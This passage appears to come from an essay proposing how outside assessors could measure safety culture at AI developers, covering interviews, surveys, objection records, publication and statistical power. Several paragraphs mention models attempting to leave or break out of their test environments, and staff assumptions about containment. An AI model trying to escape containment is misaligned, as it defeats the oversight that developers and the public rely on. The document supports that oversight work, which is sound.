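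A developer that wanted to know more could pay outsiders to study it. Each part of the following design addresses a weakness that researchers have found in other industries.

| Part | Weakness elsewhere | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential interviews with staff whom the assessors choose | Interviewees at the Dutch service company had volunteered | Espoused values, with clues to the core |
| The same survey every six months | One survey can't show whether poor scores came before or after trouble | Espoused values |
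| Observation of launch decisions | Surveys reassured managers at Snorre A | Artefacts |
| Records of overruled objections | Inquiries pick out the warnings that came before a disaster | Artefacts |
| Written predictions | Assessors infer beliefs from behaviour, then use them to explain it | Core |
| Publication whatever the result | Researchers tend to revisit an assessment only after an accident | All |

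Assessors would choose interviewees at random from the full staff list, including executives, and would not tell managers who took part. If 5% of staff know about a problem, 60 random interviews have about a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only a team of ten in a company of 3,000 knows, the chance falls to about 18%, so the assessors should also seek out the teams that run the most dangerous tests. Interviewing staff this way would require far more freedom than OpenAI has given its embedded assessors from Apollo.

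The survey could adapt the statements that did best at the chemical company. "Health and safety problems are promptly corrected" might become "When someone finds a flaw in a test environment, we fix it promptly". Nobody knows yet whether that wording predicts anything at an AI company, but the repeated surveys would help to find out.

Observers who sit in on launch decisions should note whether managers ask for evidence that the model is safe or for evidence that it is dangerous. Before Challenger, NASA managers wrongly asked for evidence of danger. Observers should also watch how the company responds to bad results. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it. The bank changed assumptions in its risk model in response, and it collapsed about two and a half years later, after selling bonds at a loss as rates rose.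 An AI company whose model fails a safety test can likewise change the test instead of the model. This is sometimes right, because tests can be faulty, but a company that does it nearly every time probably isn't learning much from its tests. People behave better when watched, so observers should stay for months and compare what they see with the minutes of meetings they missed.

Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies record safety objections formally, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the chain of managers who want to launch. The assessors would need the whole file, including the objections that managers accepted and those that turned out to be wrong. Otherwise an outsider who reads one ignored warning after an accident can't tell whether it was one of three or one of 3,000. A thin file could mean that staff had few worries or that they saw no point in writing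 them down, and the interviews should help to show which.

The written predictions would work as in the sealed test described earlier. An assessor who thinks staff assume that models can't get out of a test environment might predict that engineers will take the next unexplained network alert for a software fault and not investigate it for days. Barkett and colleagues also recommend "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine before a launch that it has gone badly wrong and write down how. These could help assessors find unstated beliefs. If 30 engineers write pre-mortems and none mentions containment, they may be taking it for granted. But like the assessors at BP, whoever reads the pre-mortems has to know enough to notice what is missing.

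Publication would be the hardest part to negotiate. All 12 frameworks scored zero on letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Barkett and colleagues point to two models from American aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently of the regulator and publishes its findings in full, while the Aviation Safety Reporting System lets people report problems anonymously and without blame. A culture assessment needs both independent publication and confidentiality, because staff won't speak freely if their words may be made public, and the public has little reason to trust a report that the company can suppress. The contract could set the publication date in advance, keep what individuals say confidential, and let the company remove security details as long as the report marks every cut.

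A company that pays its assessors can choose lenient ones. Barkett and colleagues want someone other than the company to pay them. An industry body like INPO could collect a fee from every developer, choose the assessors and send the same team to each company, which would also make the results easier to compare.

### Six companies are too few

Even if six leading developers all took part, the study would be too small to show that culture predicts accidents. With six companies, the correlation between culture scores and later incidents would have to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The better results from American nuclear plants were around 0.3. If the true correlation at AI companies were the same, a study of six would have about an 8% chance of a significant result, compared with 5% if there were no link. Any significant result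 would also exaggerate the link nearly threefold, because only correlations above 0.81 would be significant.

Researchers would do better to study smaller units. If each company has 15 teams that train or test advanced models, there are 90 teams in all, and a correlation of about 0.21 would be enough. Teams in the same company share bosses and rules, so researchers should compare each team with others at its own company. This barely changes the threshold. But such a study can't detect the effect of a belief that everyone at a company shares, which may be the most dangerous kind.

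Researchers could also test whether launches that went ahead over more objections needed more emergency fixes afterwards, although there are fewer launches to study. Robinson's 12 major launches at OpenAI average three or four a year. At four a year each, six companies would produce 48 launches in two years, and the threshold would be about 0.28.

Researchers could also count near misses, such as a model's attempts to leave its test environment, but the number depends on the models as well as the staff. A more capable model may make more attempts even if the staff are just as careful, and a company that doubles its testing will probably see more of them. Researchers should therefore count attempts per thousand test runs and also measure things that staff control, such as how long an alert waits before somebody looks at it or how many tests start without the required approval.

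Any result would also go out of date quickly. If a company doubles its workforce every year and loses a tenth of its existing staff, only 45% of its people after one year, and 20% after two, will have been there at the time of the original survey. Newcomers may pick up the old assumptions, as Schein would expect, or bring their own. Each new survey should therefore report long-serving staff and newcomers separately, so that readers can tell whether a change in the results comes from existing staff changing their views or from changes in who works there.

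The danger can change even if the culture doesn't. Engineers who assumed in 2023 that a model couldn't break out of its test environment were probably right about the models they had. The same assumption was dangerous by July 2026, but a survey that asked about it in both years might have found no change in the answers.
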